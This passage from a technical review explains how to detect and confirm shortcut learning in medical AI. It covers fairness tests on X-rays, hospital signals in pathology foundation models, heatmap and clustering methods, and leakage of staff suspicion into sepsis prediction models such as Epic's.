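For age, the study measured unfairness by *separation*, or how quickly sensitivity and the false-alarm rate change as patients get older. A separation of 0 means no steady change. A separation of 0.01 means the odds of a positive output rise by about 11% per decade of age, averaged over patients with and without the disease.

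### Results for X-rays and skin disease

The researchers first checked that ShorT responds to a shortcut of known strength. In the NIH chest X-rays, patients with effusion were on average about three years older than patients without it. They created a biased version of the data by removing mainly older patients without effusion and younger patients with it, which widened the gap to 11.2 years. They also created a balanced version with similar ages in both groups.

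They then applied the test to two other tasks, detecting an enlarged heart in the CheXpert X-rays and acne in skin images. The table shows the rank correlation between encoding and unfairness. A positive value means that models with stronger encoding were less fair. The study used the probe's error to measure how strongly models encoded age, so its published correlations for age have the opposite sign.

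| Disease and attribute | Training data | Correlation | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effusion, age | Biased | 0.67 | below 0.001 |
| Effusion, age | Original | 0.22 | 0.016 |
| Effusion, age | Balanced | −0.12 | 0.22 |
| Enlarged heart, race | Original | 0.47 | below 0.001 |
| Acne, age | Original | 0.18 | 0.075 |

The effusion results follow the expected pattern, with the clearest sign of a shortcut in the biased data and none in the balanced data. AUC would not have exposed the problem, because it averaged 0.901 with the biased data, 0.882 with the original and 0.883 with the balanced.

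These experiments also provide direct evidence that encoding is a poor measure of reliance. Among models whose probes predicted age about equally well, with errors of 8.5 to 9.5 years, those trained on balanced data had an average separation of 0.0016, which changes the odds of a positive output by 1.6% per decade of age. Those trained on biased data averaged 0.0384, or 47% per decade.

Making the model encode age less strongly roughly halved the unfairness caused by the biased data, but slightly lowered AUC. Balancing the data worked better and did not lower performance. For detecting an enlarged heart, some models that encoded race less strongly were fairer than the ordinary model and just as accurate, so the developers could have used one of them instead.

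For acne, a shortcut did not explain the unequal results by age described earlier. Separation in the ordinary models was between 0.058 and 0.076, meaning the odds roughly doubled with each decade of age, and the models encoded age strongly. But changing how strongly they encoded age had no clear, systematic effect on the unfairness.

This does not rule out a shortcut. The correlation for acne, 0.18, is not much smaller than the 0.22 for effusion in the original data, which the study counts as shortcut learning, but only the effusion result is significant at the usual 5% level. Training more models can make even a weak correlation significant. ShorT also does not measure how much of the unfairness a shortcut causes.

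The test can mislead if the encoding barely varies between models, or if some patient groups are too small to measure fairness reliably. Strongly suppressing an attribute can also damage the rest of the representation, so a tester should check that the correlation holds among models with similar AUCs.

The study did not test the hospital as a cue, but a tester could adapt the method by having the second output predict the hospital and comparing sensitivity and specificity between hospitals. If one hospital's pneumonia cases are subtler, every model will miss more of them, and the resulting gap in sensitivity should stay about the same as the encoding changes. A gap caused by a shortcut should grow as the encoding gets stronger. ShorT requires retraining, so a hospital that has bought a finished model usually cannot run the test. The results also describe a way of training the model rather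 than any one trained model.

### How strongly pathology models encode the hospital

Pathology developers often keep a foundation model fixed and train only a small classifier on slides from their own hospitals. The classifier then receives whatever the foundation model encodes about those hospitals.

*Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* measured how strongly models encode the medical centre, using 2,000 small image patches from five centres and five cancer types. For UNI, a 2024 foundation model, a simple probe identified the centre with 95.6% accuracy and the cancer type with 71.3%. For Phikon-v2, the figures were 99.3% and 83%. Always guessing one of the largest centres would have been right for 25% of patches. *Beyond Diagnostic Performance* (2025) also found that representations from three pathology models identified the institution effectively.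 It lists image resolution and storage protocols among the causes.

The first study also introduced a *robustness index*, which compares each patch with the 50 patches whose representations are most similar to its own:

R = neighbours with the same cancer type / neighbours from the same centre

Both counts are totals over all patches. UNI had an index of 0.88 and Phikon-v2 0.74, so the centre influenced similarity more than the cancer type did. Of the ten models, only Virchow2 scored above 1, at 1.2. A tester should read the index together with the model's accuracy, because a representation with no information about centre or cancer type would score about 1 in these data, where two random patches are as likely to share a centre as a cancer type.

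The errors that the researchers traced to images from the same centre, mentioned in the first section, came from a classifier that gives each patch the most common label among its nearest neighbours. When it made a mistake, they checked where the misleading neighbours came from. If the centre had no influence, about 20% would have come from the same centre as the patch. For Phikon-v2, over 95% of the closest misleading neighbours did. This is good evidence that the centre causes errors in a nearest-neighbour classifier, which compares whole representations, but a classifier that learns its own weights could give little weight to information about the centre.

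Models that predicted the centre more accurately also tended to predict the cancer type more accurately. The researchers therefore question whether the high scores for cancer type depend on the centre. The correlation could also arise because better models preserve more detail of every kind, medical and technical.

### Removing the hospital from UNI

Zhang and Luber (2025), in *Adversarial Hospital-Invariant Feature Learning for WSI Patch Classification*, tried to remove information about the hospital without changing the foundation model. They trained a small projection network to convert each of the model's representations into a new one. One classifier used the new representation to predict the type of breast cancer, and another used it to predict the hospital. As in ShorT with a negative *s*, they reversed the gradient from the hospital classifier, so the projection learned to make the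 hospital harder to identify.

The slides came from four hospitals that contributed to The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public archive. To limit differences between patients, Zhang and Luber used only slides from white women aged 60 to 79. They tested ten pathology models and ResNet-50, a network with no pathology training. The table shows the AUCs for seven of them before and after the projection.

| Model | Hospital, before | Hospital, after | Cancer type, before | Cancer type, after |
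|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phikon-v2 | 0.992 | 0.763 | 0.947 | 0.937 |
| Phikon | 0.981 | 0.735 | 0.941 | 0.926 |
| UNI2-h | 0.957 | 0.514 | 0.982 | 0.970 |
| UNI | 0.948 | 0.579 | 0.982 | 0.961 |
| Virchow | 0.910 | 0.494 | 0.983 | 0.973 |
| MUSK | 0.898 | 0.500 | 0.988 | 0.975 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.831 | 0.512 | 0.931 | 0.931 |

For UNI, the hospital classifier lost most of its advantage over chance, while the AUC for cancer type fell by only 0.021. Not every method preserves the cancer information this well. When Zhang and Luber used canonical correlation analysis to align the hospitals' representations, the AUC fell to 0.45 for hospital and 0.47 for cancer type. A weak reversal setting left much of the hospital information in place, and a very strong one made the cancer classification worse.

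The representations may still contain hospital information despite the score of 0.579. Zhang and Luber do not describe training a new hospital classifier on the finished representations. If the score comes from the classifier that the projection was trained to defeat, a new one might identify hospitals much more accurately, as Islam and colleagues found with harmonised brain scans.

The results for MUSK make this concern more serious. Its hospital AUC was 0.5000 with a standard deviation of 0.0000 across five rounds of testing, which normally means that the classifier gave every patch the same output. But the representations differed enough to predict the cancer type with an AUC of 0.975. The hospital classifier may therefore have failed, in which case its score would be weak evidence of what the representations contain.

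The drop in performance may also be larger than it looks. UNI's AUC for cancer type fell by 0.021, which is within the variation between rounds, but the share of patch pairs it ranked wrongly about doubled, from 1.8% to 3.9%. The AUC fell for every pathology model except CONCH. Zhang and Luber had used CONCH to select the patches, keeping only those it classified correctly and with high confidence, so the test probably contained few difficult cases.

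Even removing all the hospital information would not show that the original cancer classifier had relied on it. To test that, Zhang and Luber would have needed to vary the link between hospital and cancer type, or compare errors as the encoding changed. They claim in their abstract that the method helps particularly at unseen hospitals, but their published results come from new slides from the same hospitals.

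Phuntsho and colleagues warn that making a scanner or site harder to predict does not by itself show that a model is clinically robust. Their review describes a more relevant test by Vardi and colleagues (2026), who adapted UNI to lung cancer slides while penalising differences between hospitals. At hospitals absent from training, as a new hospital would be, balanced accuracy rose modestly, from 81.6% to 83.8%. In a separate experiment that used unlabelled slides from the target hospital, it rose from 78.8% to 84.9%.

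Adapting a model to local data can also make it transfer less well. In another study from the review, Enda and colleagues (2026) retrained all of UNI on brain tumour slides. On local slides, the retrained model did about as well as a simple classifier built on the unchanged UNI, but it did worse on an external collection. It may have learned local artefacts, though ordinary overfitting could produce the same result.

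### Comparing ways to separate the cue from the disease

Removing a cue from a representation is one form of *feature disentanglement*, which aims to keep information about the disease apart from information about a confounder. Müller and Berens compared several disentanglement methods on the X-rays described earlier, in which the confounder was the patient's sex, and on handwritten digits and retinal scans with equally strong misleading links. In the scans, the disease sign was drusen (deposits under the retina), and the confounder was an artificial filter that imitated noise from the imaging equipment. The filter is the closest of their confounders to a site artefact.

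They tested these approaches:

- **Rebalancing** shows the network the rare combinations more often.
- **Adversarial training** reverses the gradient from an output that predicts the confounder, as Zhang and Luber did.
- **Splitting the representation** gives the disease and the confounder separate parts and penalises any statistical dependence between them. The researchers tried three measures of dependence: distance correlation, mutual information and maximum mean discrepancy (MMD).

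The table shows two results for each medical task. The AUC comes from a test set with the misleading link reversed, so a low value indicates reliance on the confounder. The percentage is a probe's accuracy at identifying the confounder from the part of the representation used for the disease, where chance is 50%. The last column gives the training time for the X-rays.

| Method | Effusion AUC | Sex identified | Drusen AUC | Filter identified | Minutes |
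|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.46 | 85% | 0.74 | 84% | 6 |
| Rebalancing | 0.84 | 67% | 0.90 | 80% | 2 |
| Adversarial | 0.64 | 69% | 0.93 | 76% | 19 |
| Adversarial + rebalancing | 0.72 | 61% | 0.92 | 65% | 8 |
| Distance correlation | 0.49 | 76% | 0.88 | 77% | 14 |
| Distance correlation + rebalancing | 0.85 | 54% | 0.98 | 55% | 3 |
| Mutual information | 0.85 | 52% | 0.97 | 53% | 52 |
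| Mutual information + rebalancing | 0.84 | 50% | 0.97 | 54% | 23 |
| MMD | 0.49 | 82% | 0.82 | 88% | 5 |
| MMD + rebalancing | 0.77 | 60% | 0.93 | 96% | 1 |

Mutual information, and distance correlation combined with rebalancing, gave the best overall results. Both reduced reliance and encoding without lowering the AUC for effusion on the standard test set. On the digits, however, mutual information took 501 minutes to train, compared with 3 for distance correlation with rebalancing and 1 for ordinary training. MMD alone was quick, but it lowered the standard AUC for effusion from 0.79 to 0.74 and barely reduced reliance.

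A probe could still identify the patient's sex fairly well after rebalancing alone, even though rebalancing had greatly reduced the model's reliance on sex. The retinal scans show the difference between encoding and reliance more clearly. With MMD and rebalancing, a probe identified the filter more easily than after ordinary training (96% against 84%), yet the AUC on the reversed test set was higher (0.93 against 0.74). The same happened with the digits, so a developer who judged these models only by probing would have rejected the better ones.

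The benchmark is a limited guide to hospital data. Its representations contained only four numbers, two for the disease and two for the confounder, so the methods may behave differently in a large foundation model. The benefits were also generally smaller when the misleading link was weaker. Each method needs a label for the confounder, and each experiment included only one confounder. A network may switch to another cue, as with the knee X-rays, so a developer who removes information about the scanner should test the new model for the other cues on the audit's list.

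## Searching for shortcuts nobody has listed

A tester can edit a cue, or match patients on it, only after identifying it. Removing the true signal can show that another cue exists, but usually not what it is. To find candidate cues, a tester can examine which parts of the input contribute to the predictions, which cases the model gets wrong, and which patterns it learned first.

### Heatmaps

For an image, the scores that an attribution method gives to each part form a heatmap. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, used a method called *layer-wise relevance propagation*. It starts from the network's output and works backwards, dividing each unit's score among the units that feed into it:

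R_i = Σ_j (z_ij / Σ_k z_kj) R_j

Here *z_ij* is what unit *i* contributes to unit *j* in the next layer, and *R_j* is the score of unit *j*. If a unit has a score of 6 and receives contributions of 2 and 1 from two units below it, those units get scores of 4 and 2. At the end, the pixel scores add up to the output.

Lapuschkin and colleagues compared two classifiers that both recognised horses well in PASCAL VOC 2007, a public collection of 9,963 photographs. The heatmaps for a deep neural network highlighted the horse and rider, but those for an older type of classifier mostly highlighted the lower left corner. About a fifth of the horse photographs had a source tag there, which nobody had noticed before.

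The researchers then edited the photographs and confirmed that the older classifier relied on the tag, as the heatmaps had suggested. Removing the tag from horse pictures considerably weakened the older classifier's output but hardly affected the network's. Adding a tag to a picture of a Ferrari changed the older classifier's answer from "car" to "horse".

### Clustering many heatmaps

Nobody can study thousands of heatmaps one by one, so Lapuschkin and colleagues developed *spectral relevance analysis*, or SpRAy:

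1. Compute a heatmap for every image in a category.
2. Shrink the heatmaps to the same small size.
3. Group similar heatmaps with a clustering algorithm.
4. Use the algorithm's eigenvalues, which indicate how cleanly the heatmaps separate, to pick out distinct groups.
5. Look at images from each group and work out what their heatmaps have in common.

For the older classifier, SpRAy found four groups of horse pictures. One centred on the horse and rider, one on hurdles and other riding equipment, one on the source tag in upright pictures, and one on the source tag in wide pictures.

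The method also found that the neural network used padding to recognise aeroplanes. Software had padded the photographs at the edges to make them square, and in aeroplane pictures the padding was mostly plain blue. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output. The researchers had missed this shortcut when they inspected heatmaps from all 20 categories by eye.

The two groups for one tag suggest that the clustering depends partly on where a cue appears. A marker that is always in the same corner of an X-ray should therefore be easier to find than scanner noise spread over the whole image. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) tested SpRAy on small image collections with very strong misleading links. SpRAy performed poorly when the features were complex and when very few cases lacked the misleading link.

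Somebody also has to interpret the groups. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) gives a similar task to an AI agent. The agent sees five X-rays that most strongly activate one internal feature of a collapsed-lung classifier, and scores the feature from 0 (evidence of the disease) to 10 (clearly misleading). However, the agent's instructions already name the chest drain as a shortcut, so it knows of at least one to look for.

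### When heatmaps mislead

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations reveal a cue that the user doesn't suspect. They trained networks on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. In some training sets, they added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the images in one category.

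The first step was to establish which networks relied on the cue. A network counted as relying on it if adding the cue to images from other categories changed more than 85% of the network's answers to the cue's category, and as sound if it changed less than 10%.

The table shows how similar the heatmaps were in three comparisons for the tag. Each range in the table covers four heatmap methods. Adebayo and colleagues treat values of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity and values above 0.75 as high.

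| Heatmaps compared | Hand X-rays | Dog photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Relying network on tagged images, and an ideal heatmap showing only the tag | 0.65–0.81 | 0.71–0.88 |
| Sound network on tagged images, and the same ideal heatmap | 0.46–0.61 | 0.73–0.81 |
| Relying and sound networks, both on images without the tag | 0.35–0.75 | 0.39–0.64 |

The first row shows that heatmaps can find a visible tag if the image contains one. But they also raised false alarms by highlighting the tag for sound networks, which did not rely on it. With the simplest method, on dog photographs, the sound network's heatmaps were closer to the ideal than those of the network that relied on the tag (0.76 against 0.71).

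Adebayo and colleagues take the third row as evidence that heatmaps do not reveal an unknown cue. On their scale, though, several of these values show weak similarity, so the two networks' heatmaps did differ. The conclusion still holds in practice, because a tester usually has no sound network to compare against, and a heatmap cannot highlight a tag that is absent from the image. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background.

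The researchers also asked 200 people to rate, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely), whether they would recommend a dog-breed model for use. About half had trained a machine learning model. Without an explanation, the median rating for a model that relied on the cue was 4. With heatmaps it was 3, even among participants who had been told about possible misleading cues. Heatmaps therefore made people more cautious but did not lead them to reject the model.

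The median fell to 2 only among participants who knew about the possible cues and saw concept scores. These scores measure how strongly a prediction depends on a concept that the user defines, so somebody has to think of the tag first. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues, however, that some explanations may be effective even for unknown cues.

Heatmaps can reveal a shortcut nobody suspected, as they did with the source tag on the horse pictures, but the researchers had looked at pictures that contained the tag. A tester should therefore sample cases from every site, device and department instead of choosing a few typical ones. Once the tester suspects a particular shortcut, Adebayo and colleagues recommend computing heatmaps on inputs that contain it, for the category associated with it.

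### Comparing the heatmaps of three models

Sometimes a tester suspects an attribute, such as the patient's sex, but doesn't know which part of the image reveals it. Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, developed a method called OSCAR for this situation. It has five steps:

1. Besides the model under test, train a reference model for the same disease on data balanced for the attribute, and a third model to predict the attribute.
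2. Compute a heatmap from each model for every test image.
3. Divide each heatmap into regions and rank them by average score.
4. Take each region's median rank over all images, which gives one ranking per model.
5. Measure how well the tested model's ranking agrees with the attribute model's, beyond what the reference model explains.

The last step uses a *partial correlation*:

ρ = corr(e_test, e_attribute)

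Each *e* is the residual from regressing a model's ranking on the reference model's ranking. A high ρ means the tested model differs from the reference in the same regions that reveal the attribute.

Achara and colleagues trained networks to detect pleural effusion on 10,000 chest X-rays, 9,950 of which showed either a woman with an effusion or a man without one. OSCAR's partial correlation was between 0.90 and 0.92 for one network design and between 0.76 and 0.80 for another, depending on how they divided the images. It fell towards zero as they added more men with an effusion and women without one. The AUC of a probe for sex barely changed in the first design, from 0.924 when sex and effusion were most strongly linked to 0.909 with balanced data. OSCAR therefore tracked the strength of the shortcut much better than the probe did.

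OSCAR also maps how much each region adds to the correlation. To check these maps, the researchers reduced the influence of the suspected regions inside the network and increased that of regions linked to the task. They then measured *worst-group accuracy*, the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of label and sex. For one network that recognised blond hair in photographs of faces, it rose from 21% to 75%, but stayed at about 21% on average when they used randomly rearranged maps instead. For the X-rays, it rose from 26% to 30% in one design and fell from 35% to 33% in the other. The maps clearly marked influential regions in the faces, but the evidence for the X-rays is weak.

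The method requires images in which the same region shows roughly the same part of the body. Its significance test shuffles regions as if they were independent, but neighbouring parts of a heatmap tend to have similar scores, so the p-values may be too small. Achara and colleagues tested only sex as an attribute, but a tester could train the third model to predict the hospital instead.

One map for a whole collection can hide shortcuts that affect only some images. In *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026) kept a separate map for each image and clustered the maps. They tested two types of network on five collections covering faces, birds, chest X-rays, pathology slides and skin lesions. They found several patterns with different error rates within the same collection, and the clusters helped locate images the model was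 likely to get wrong.

A region on these maps can score highly because both models ranked it *lower* than the reference model would predict, so a bright patch does not always mark a place the tested model relies on. Hiding the regions linked to the disease considerably reduced performance, which shows those regions matter but doesn't prove the other regions contain a shortcut.

### Groups of unusual errors

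A model that relies on a shortcut should make most of its errors where the cue and the label disagree. In the first section's example, the model that recognised only the hospital was wrong about 720 of 2,000 patients, the 700 healthy patients at Hospital A and the 20 ill patients at Hospital B.

A tester can search for such groups without knowing the cue:

1. Run the model on labelled cases that it did not see in training.
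2. Group the cases by their recorded attributes or, if the records contain too little, by the similarity of their representations.
3. Compare error rates between groups with the same label.
4. Inspect the worst groups for something their cases share.

In the study of collapsed lungs, for example, a tester who saw only a group of missed cases might have noticed that none had a chest drain.

According to Achara, Manickam and colleagues, a group of errors does not show which feature the model used or where it appears. The cases may contain one misleading cue or several, or they may show few signs of the disease. The search also needs cases that contradict the shortcut, and an internal test set drawn from the early COVID-19 collections would contain none.

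*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes a method for investigating an error once the tester has found it. The method looks for the training images, and the regions within them, that did most to push the model towards the wrong answer. In one experiment, the researchers put a coloured square in the corner of some training photographs of dogs and varied the share from 0% to 100% in 17 steps. They then added the square to photographs of ships and traced the model's answers back to its training images. As the share of marked dogs grew, the method increasingly highlighted the square. But a square that always appears in the same corner is easy to find, so the result may not apply to fainter site artefacts.

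### Cues learned early or in shallow layers

Networks often learn an easy cue before a difficult one. *Bias in the Shadows* (2026), a study of shortcuts in encrypted internet traffic, describes SPARE, a method that clusters cases early in training to find those with a shortcut. Delzer and Bender describe a related method, Just Train Twice, which trains a weak first model and treats the cases it gets wrong as likely members of underrepresented groups, such as patients who lack the shortcut.

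A tester could compare the pneumonia cases that a network learns first with those it learns last. If most of the early ones came from a portable scanner, the network may be using traces of the scanner as a shortcut. But large, obvious opacities are also easy to learn, so early learning alone doesn't distinguish a shortcut from a clear sign of disease.

A finished network can provide a similar clue through its *prediction depth*, the number of layers it needs to reach its final answer for a case. *There Are No Shortcuts to Anywhere Worth Going* (Boland, Goatman and colleagues, 2024) used prediction depth together with a measure of the difference between probability distributions to identify the layers in which a shortcut appears.

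*Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024), a survey, describes the design. The researchers trained one network on ordinary images and another on images in which an artificial cue, such as a small red square, always accompanied one category. They then tested both networks on images in which the cue was equally common in the two categories, and checked whether the second network reached its answers at a shallower depth on average. The method worked for several shortcuts, data sets and network architectures.

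The survey points out two obstacles to using the method on hospital data. The method needs a comparison data set without the shortcut, which a tester usually doesn't have, and the experiments did not include natural shortcuts such as site artefacts. *Beyond Distribution Shift* (2023) suggests a third obstacle. A misleading cue reliably dominates the true signal only if it is considerably easier to learn. When the two are about equally hard to learn, the network treats them alike, so it could rely partly on the cue without any unusual change in depth.

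Researchers also disagree about how much shortcuts are confined to particular layers. Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (2025), in *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*, report that cues spread across an image appear differently in the layers than cues in one place. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) found that shortcut learning involves the whole network. In its experiments, shallow layers contributed mostly by encoding the misleading cue, and deep layers by losing the true signal. A change in a shallow layer may therefore reveal a shortcut, but correcting only that layer might not remove it.

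### Proposing and testing cues in text

Text has no equivalent of a corner or a border to inspect, but a program can check a whole collection for a particular word or phrase. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, combined such a search with a test of reliance:

1. A language model reads examples without their labels and proposes superficial patterns. It writes each one as a short expression that is either true or false for any text.
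2. The program keeps patterns that are statistically associated with a label in one part of the data and again in another part.
3. It checks whether the classifier favours the associated label when the pattern is present but the correct label is different.
4. A language model rewrites texts to remove the pattern without changing the relevant meaning, and another language model checks the result. A pattern counts as a shortcut if its removal significantly lowers the probability of the associated label.

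Ravuru and Srivastava tested this on MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs in which the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. The word "never" multiplies the odds of a contradiction by 2.86 there, but that doesn't show that a classifier uses the word. They confirmed that BERT, an older language model, relied on nine of ten patterns, and that RoBERTa, a related model, relied on six. They confirmed none on a separate task, classifying the sentiment of reviews.

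BERT and RoBERTa had the same training data, so an audit of the data alone would have produced the same suspected patterns for both, and it was the last step that showed how the models differed. BERT may have used fewer than nine separate shortcuts, however. When a text contained several suspected patterns, the language model normally removed them together, so part of the effect credited to one pattern may have come from another. The search is also limited to patterns that a language model proposes and can express as a simple rule.

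### From a suspect to a confirmed shortcut

These methods find suspected shortcuts, which an intervention or a matched test must then confirm. Editing suits a visible object, such as a marker, and matching suits an attribute shared by a group of errors, such as the scanner. For a trace spread over the whole image, the tester can vary its correlation with the disease in the training data, as in the photoacoustic study.

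Testers should confirm a suspected shortcut on new cases. If a tester checks 40 groups for unusual errors at the 5% significance level, about two will stand out by chance even if the model has no shortcut, and the same groups would stand out again if the tester reused the same cases.

Confirmation also matters because developers may use the results to correct the model. Delzer and Bender compared five correction methods, four of which need labels showing which training cases contain the cue. They tried these four with the true labels and with labels from SpRAy, and concluded that needing labels is a practical obstacle. The most consistently effective method, *counterfactual knowledge distillation*, doesn't need them and instead adds edited copies of cases to the training data.

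The researchers also could not reliably choose the best settings or model for any of the five methods, because the validation data contained very few cases without the usual link between cue and label. A hospital that finds a shortcut in its own data may therefore need to collect more of these rare cases, such as healthy patients scanned in bed, before it can tell whether a correction has worked.

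## Testing whether a record-based model predicts illness or staff suspicion

Most of the shortcuts described so far were traces in images or sound. Patient records are a more direct source of shortcuts because much of a record consists of staff decisions. A doctor who suspects sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, may order a blood culture and antibiotics. A model can then predict sepsis from those orders without detecting anything the doctor missed. Staff suspicion can be a legitimate signal for some purposes, but an early-warning model is supposed to alert staff before they suspect the illness.

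### What a record reveals about staff

Records document what happened to a patient and when, but not why, as Kervezee, Dashti and colleagues (2024) point out in *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine*. Staff monitor sicker patients more often. Hospitals take most routine blood samples in the early morning, so a sample taken at another hour is more likely to reflect staff concern about the patient. In *Diagnostic suspicion bias and machine learning*, Prasad, Aydemir and colleagues (2023) cite studies that linked illness to frequent checks of vital signs, frequent blood tests and blood tests in the middle of the night, regardless of the results.

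*Biases in electronic health record data due to processes within the healthcare system* (Agniel, Kohane and Weber, 2018) measured how informative such decisions are. The study examined 272 common laboratory tests in all 669,452 patients treated at two Boston hospitals over one year, and compared how well different facts about each test predicted survival three years later. For 68% of the tests in this comparison, the timing of the order predicted survival better than the result did. A model trained on such records would often gain more from the timing of a test than from its result, although the finding is about the data and not any particular model.

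A model can learn from staff decisions even if its inputs leave out order times, because missing results are informative too. Prasad and colleagues describe a sepsis model for emergency departments that had an AUC of 0.93 to 0.97. Its developers had replaced every missing value with −9,999. One test used to assess sepsis measures lactate, a substance that can build up in the blood of very ill patients. If the doctor had not ordered this test, the model received −9,999 as the result, so it could learn that patients without the test did not have sepsis.

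A model that predicts staff suspicion could do harm when staff overlook an illness. They order no test, the model gives a low score because there is no test, and the score reassures them. Prasad and colleagues call this an "awareness deadlock". They cite a review of 107 clinical prediction models, none of which had accounted for the fact that whether staff take a measurement is itself informative.

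### A baseline built from the pattern of measurements

A tester can find out how much these decisions reveal by training a model on them alone. This *measurement-pattern baseline* resembles the site-only baseline, with the pattern of tests in place of the site:

1. Replace every result with a yes or no for whether the measurement exists.
2. Add the time of each measurement and the number so far.
3. Train a model on this information, with the same patients, label and prediction times as the full model.
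4. Train a second model only on measurements that nearly every patient has, such as age and the vital signs taken on arrival.
5. Compare both with the full model.

Figures from Prasad and colleagues allow a crude version of the third step. The table shows when staff at Massachusetts General Hospital first tested lactate in 590 emergency patients without sepsis and 574 with it.

| First lactate test | Without sepsis | With sepsis |
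|---|---|---|
| Within 1 hour | 30% | 71% |
| After 1 to 3 hours | 13% | 20% |
| After 3 hours or more | 6% | 8% |
| Never | 51% | 1% |

Ranking these patients by how soon staff sent the test, with untested patients last, gives an AUC of about 0.78 without using any test results. The researchers' model for patients on arrival, which used nine variables such as age, blood pressure and temperature, also scored 0.78 on this group. On held-out patients, this ranking gives about 0.76, and the model scored 0.77.

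Although the scores are equal, the researchers' model is more useful because it can make its prediction when the patient arrives, whereas the timing of the lactate test is known only after staff have acted. The exact numbers would differ in an ordinary emergency department, because the researchers deliberately added patients with low blood pressure who received antibiotics.

Like the audit, this baseline examines only the data. To test whether the finished model relies on the pattern of tests, the tester can swap only the results between patients who had the same tests at similar times, leaving each patient's pattern unchanged. The swaps should ignore who was ill and keep each patient's results together so that the combinations remain plausible. If the model's AUC barely falls, the model depends little on the results and must be using something else, such as the pattern.

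### Cutting off the predictions when staff act

Another test needs no retraining because it uses the model's stored scores. The tester finds each patient's first order that suggests staff suspected the illness, discards all scores from that time onwards, and recalculates the AUC. If the model relies on staff suspicion, the AUC should fall.

However, earlier predictions are harder for any model because less information is available and the illness is less advanced. The tester should apply the same cut-off to a reference model that doesn't use staff orders. Only a larger drop in performance in the tested model than in the reference model suggests that the tested model relies on those orders.

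Many evaluations of sepsis models instead stop when a patient meets a formal definition of sepsis, which can be too late. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment times* describes a survey in which 153 clinicians read accounts of eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the patient met a widely used definition called Sepsis-3. A model could therefore warn six hours before that point and still be later than the clinician.

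If no single order marks the start of suspicion, the tester can leave a gap between the last input and the illness. Lübberstedt, Braitsch and colleagues (2026) did this in *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer*. They trained a network on blood tests from 3,905 patients with ovarian cancer or multiple myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow, to predict complications over the next two years. Because tests shortly before a diagnosis may be part of the investigation that led to it, they repeated the evaluation excluding complications recorded within 30, 60, 90 or 180 days after the last test.

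With a gap of 90 days, the AUC for death hardly changed (0.696 against 0.697), while the AUC for bacterial infections fell by 0.062. The model may have predicted infections from signs that an investigation was already under way. But blood tests may also be worse at predicting an infection three months away than one next week. Longer gaps also leave fewer cases. For several complications, only 41% to 51% remained at 180 days.

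### Version 1 of the Epic sepsis model

The sepsis model from Epic Systems, which sells record software to hospitals, is one of the most widely used prediction models in American health care. Version 1, released in 2018, is a logistic regression that gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 several times an hour. Its inputs include antibiotics, which doctors often order because they suspect an infection.

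Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) applied the cut-off test to this version in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*. They used 77,582 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 4.9% of which involved sepsis. They counted an order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test as a sign of suspicion. In 84.8% of the sepsis cases, staff placed at least one of these orders before the patient met the formal criteria.

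For each stay, the researchers took the highest score before the cut-off. The hospital's alert threshold was a score of 6.

| Predictions included | AUC | Sepsis cases found | Alerts that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before fluids | 0.61 | – | 8% |
| Before blood culture | 0.53 | – | 6% |
| Before any of the four orders | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

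Before staff had placed any of the four orders, the alerts were correct about as often as if the hospital had picked patients at random.

Some later accounts misreport these results. Mirugwe's commentary *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (2026) states that the model identified high-risk patients in 87% of cases, falling to 63% before clinicians suspected sepsis and 53% before a blood culture. These figures are AUCs, which measure how well the model ranked patients, not the percentage of cases it found. The original paper also gives the middle figure as 0.62, not 0.63.

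The commentary also misdescribes the middle cut-off. The AUC of 0.62 is for predictions made up to the time patients met the formal criteria, so it includes many made after staff had acted. For predictions made before any sign of staff suspicion, the AUC was 0.47.

### How much of the drop comes from suspicion

Part of the 0.87 reflects the length of the patients' stays. Because the researchers used each patient's highest score, somebody who stayed longer had more chances of a high one. If the scores were random numbers, each independent of the last, a patient with *m* scores would have a higher maximum than a patient with *n* scores with probability:

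P = m / (m + n)

The median hospital stay was 268 hours for patients with sepsis and 86 hours for other patients. If scores were random and unrelated to illness, a sepsis patient with the first stay would have a higher peak score than another patient with the second with probability 268 / (268 + 86), or 0.76. Real scores change gradually and depend on the patient, so the actual effect is probably much smaller, but it raises the whole-stay AUC.

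At earlier cut-offs, the effect can reverse. Patients with sepsis typically met the criteria after five hours. If the researchers counted the other patients' scores until discharge, those patients had many more chances to get a high score. This could help explain why the last AUC in the table fell below 0.5.

The reference model helps to separate these effects from suspicion. Kamran and colleagues built this simple model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, without any orders. When they moved the cut-off from the sepsis criteria to the first sign of suspicion, its AUC fell by 0.09, from 0.60 to 0.51, while the Epic model's fell by 0.15. The difference of 0.06 is a better estimate of the effect of staff orders than the full 0.15 drop, but it is rough because the two models also differ in other ways.

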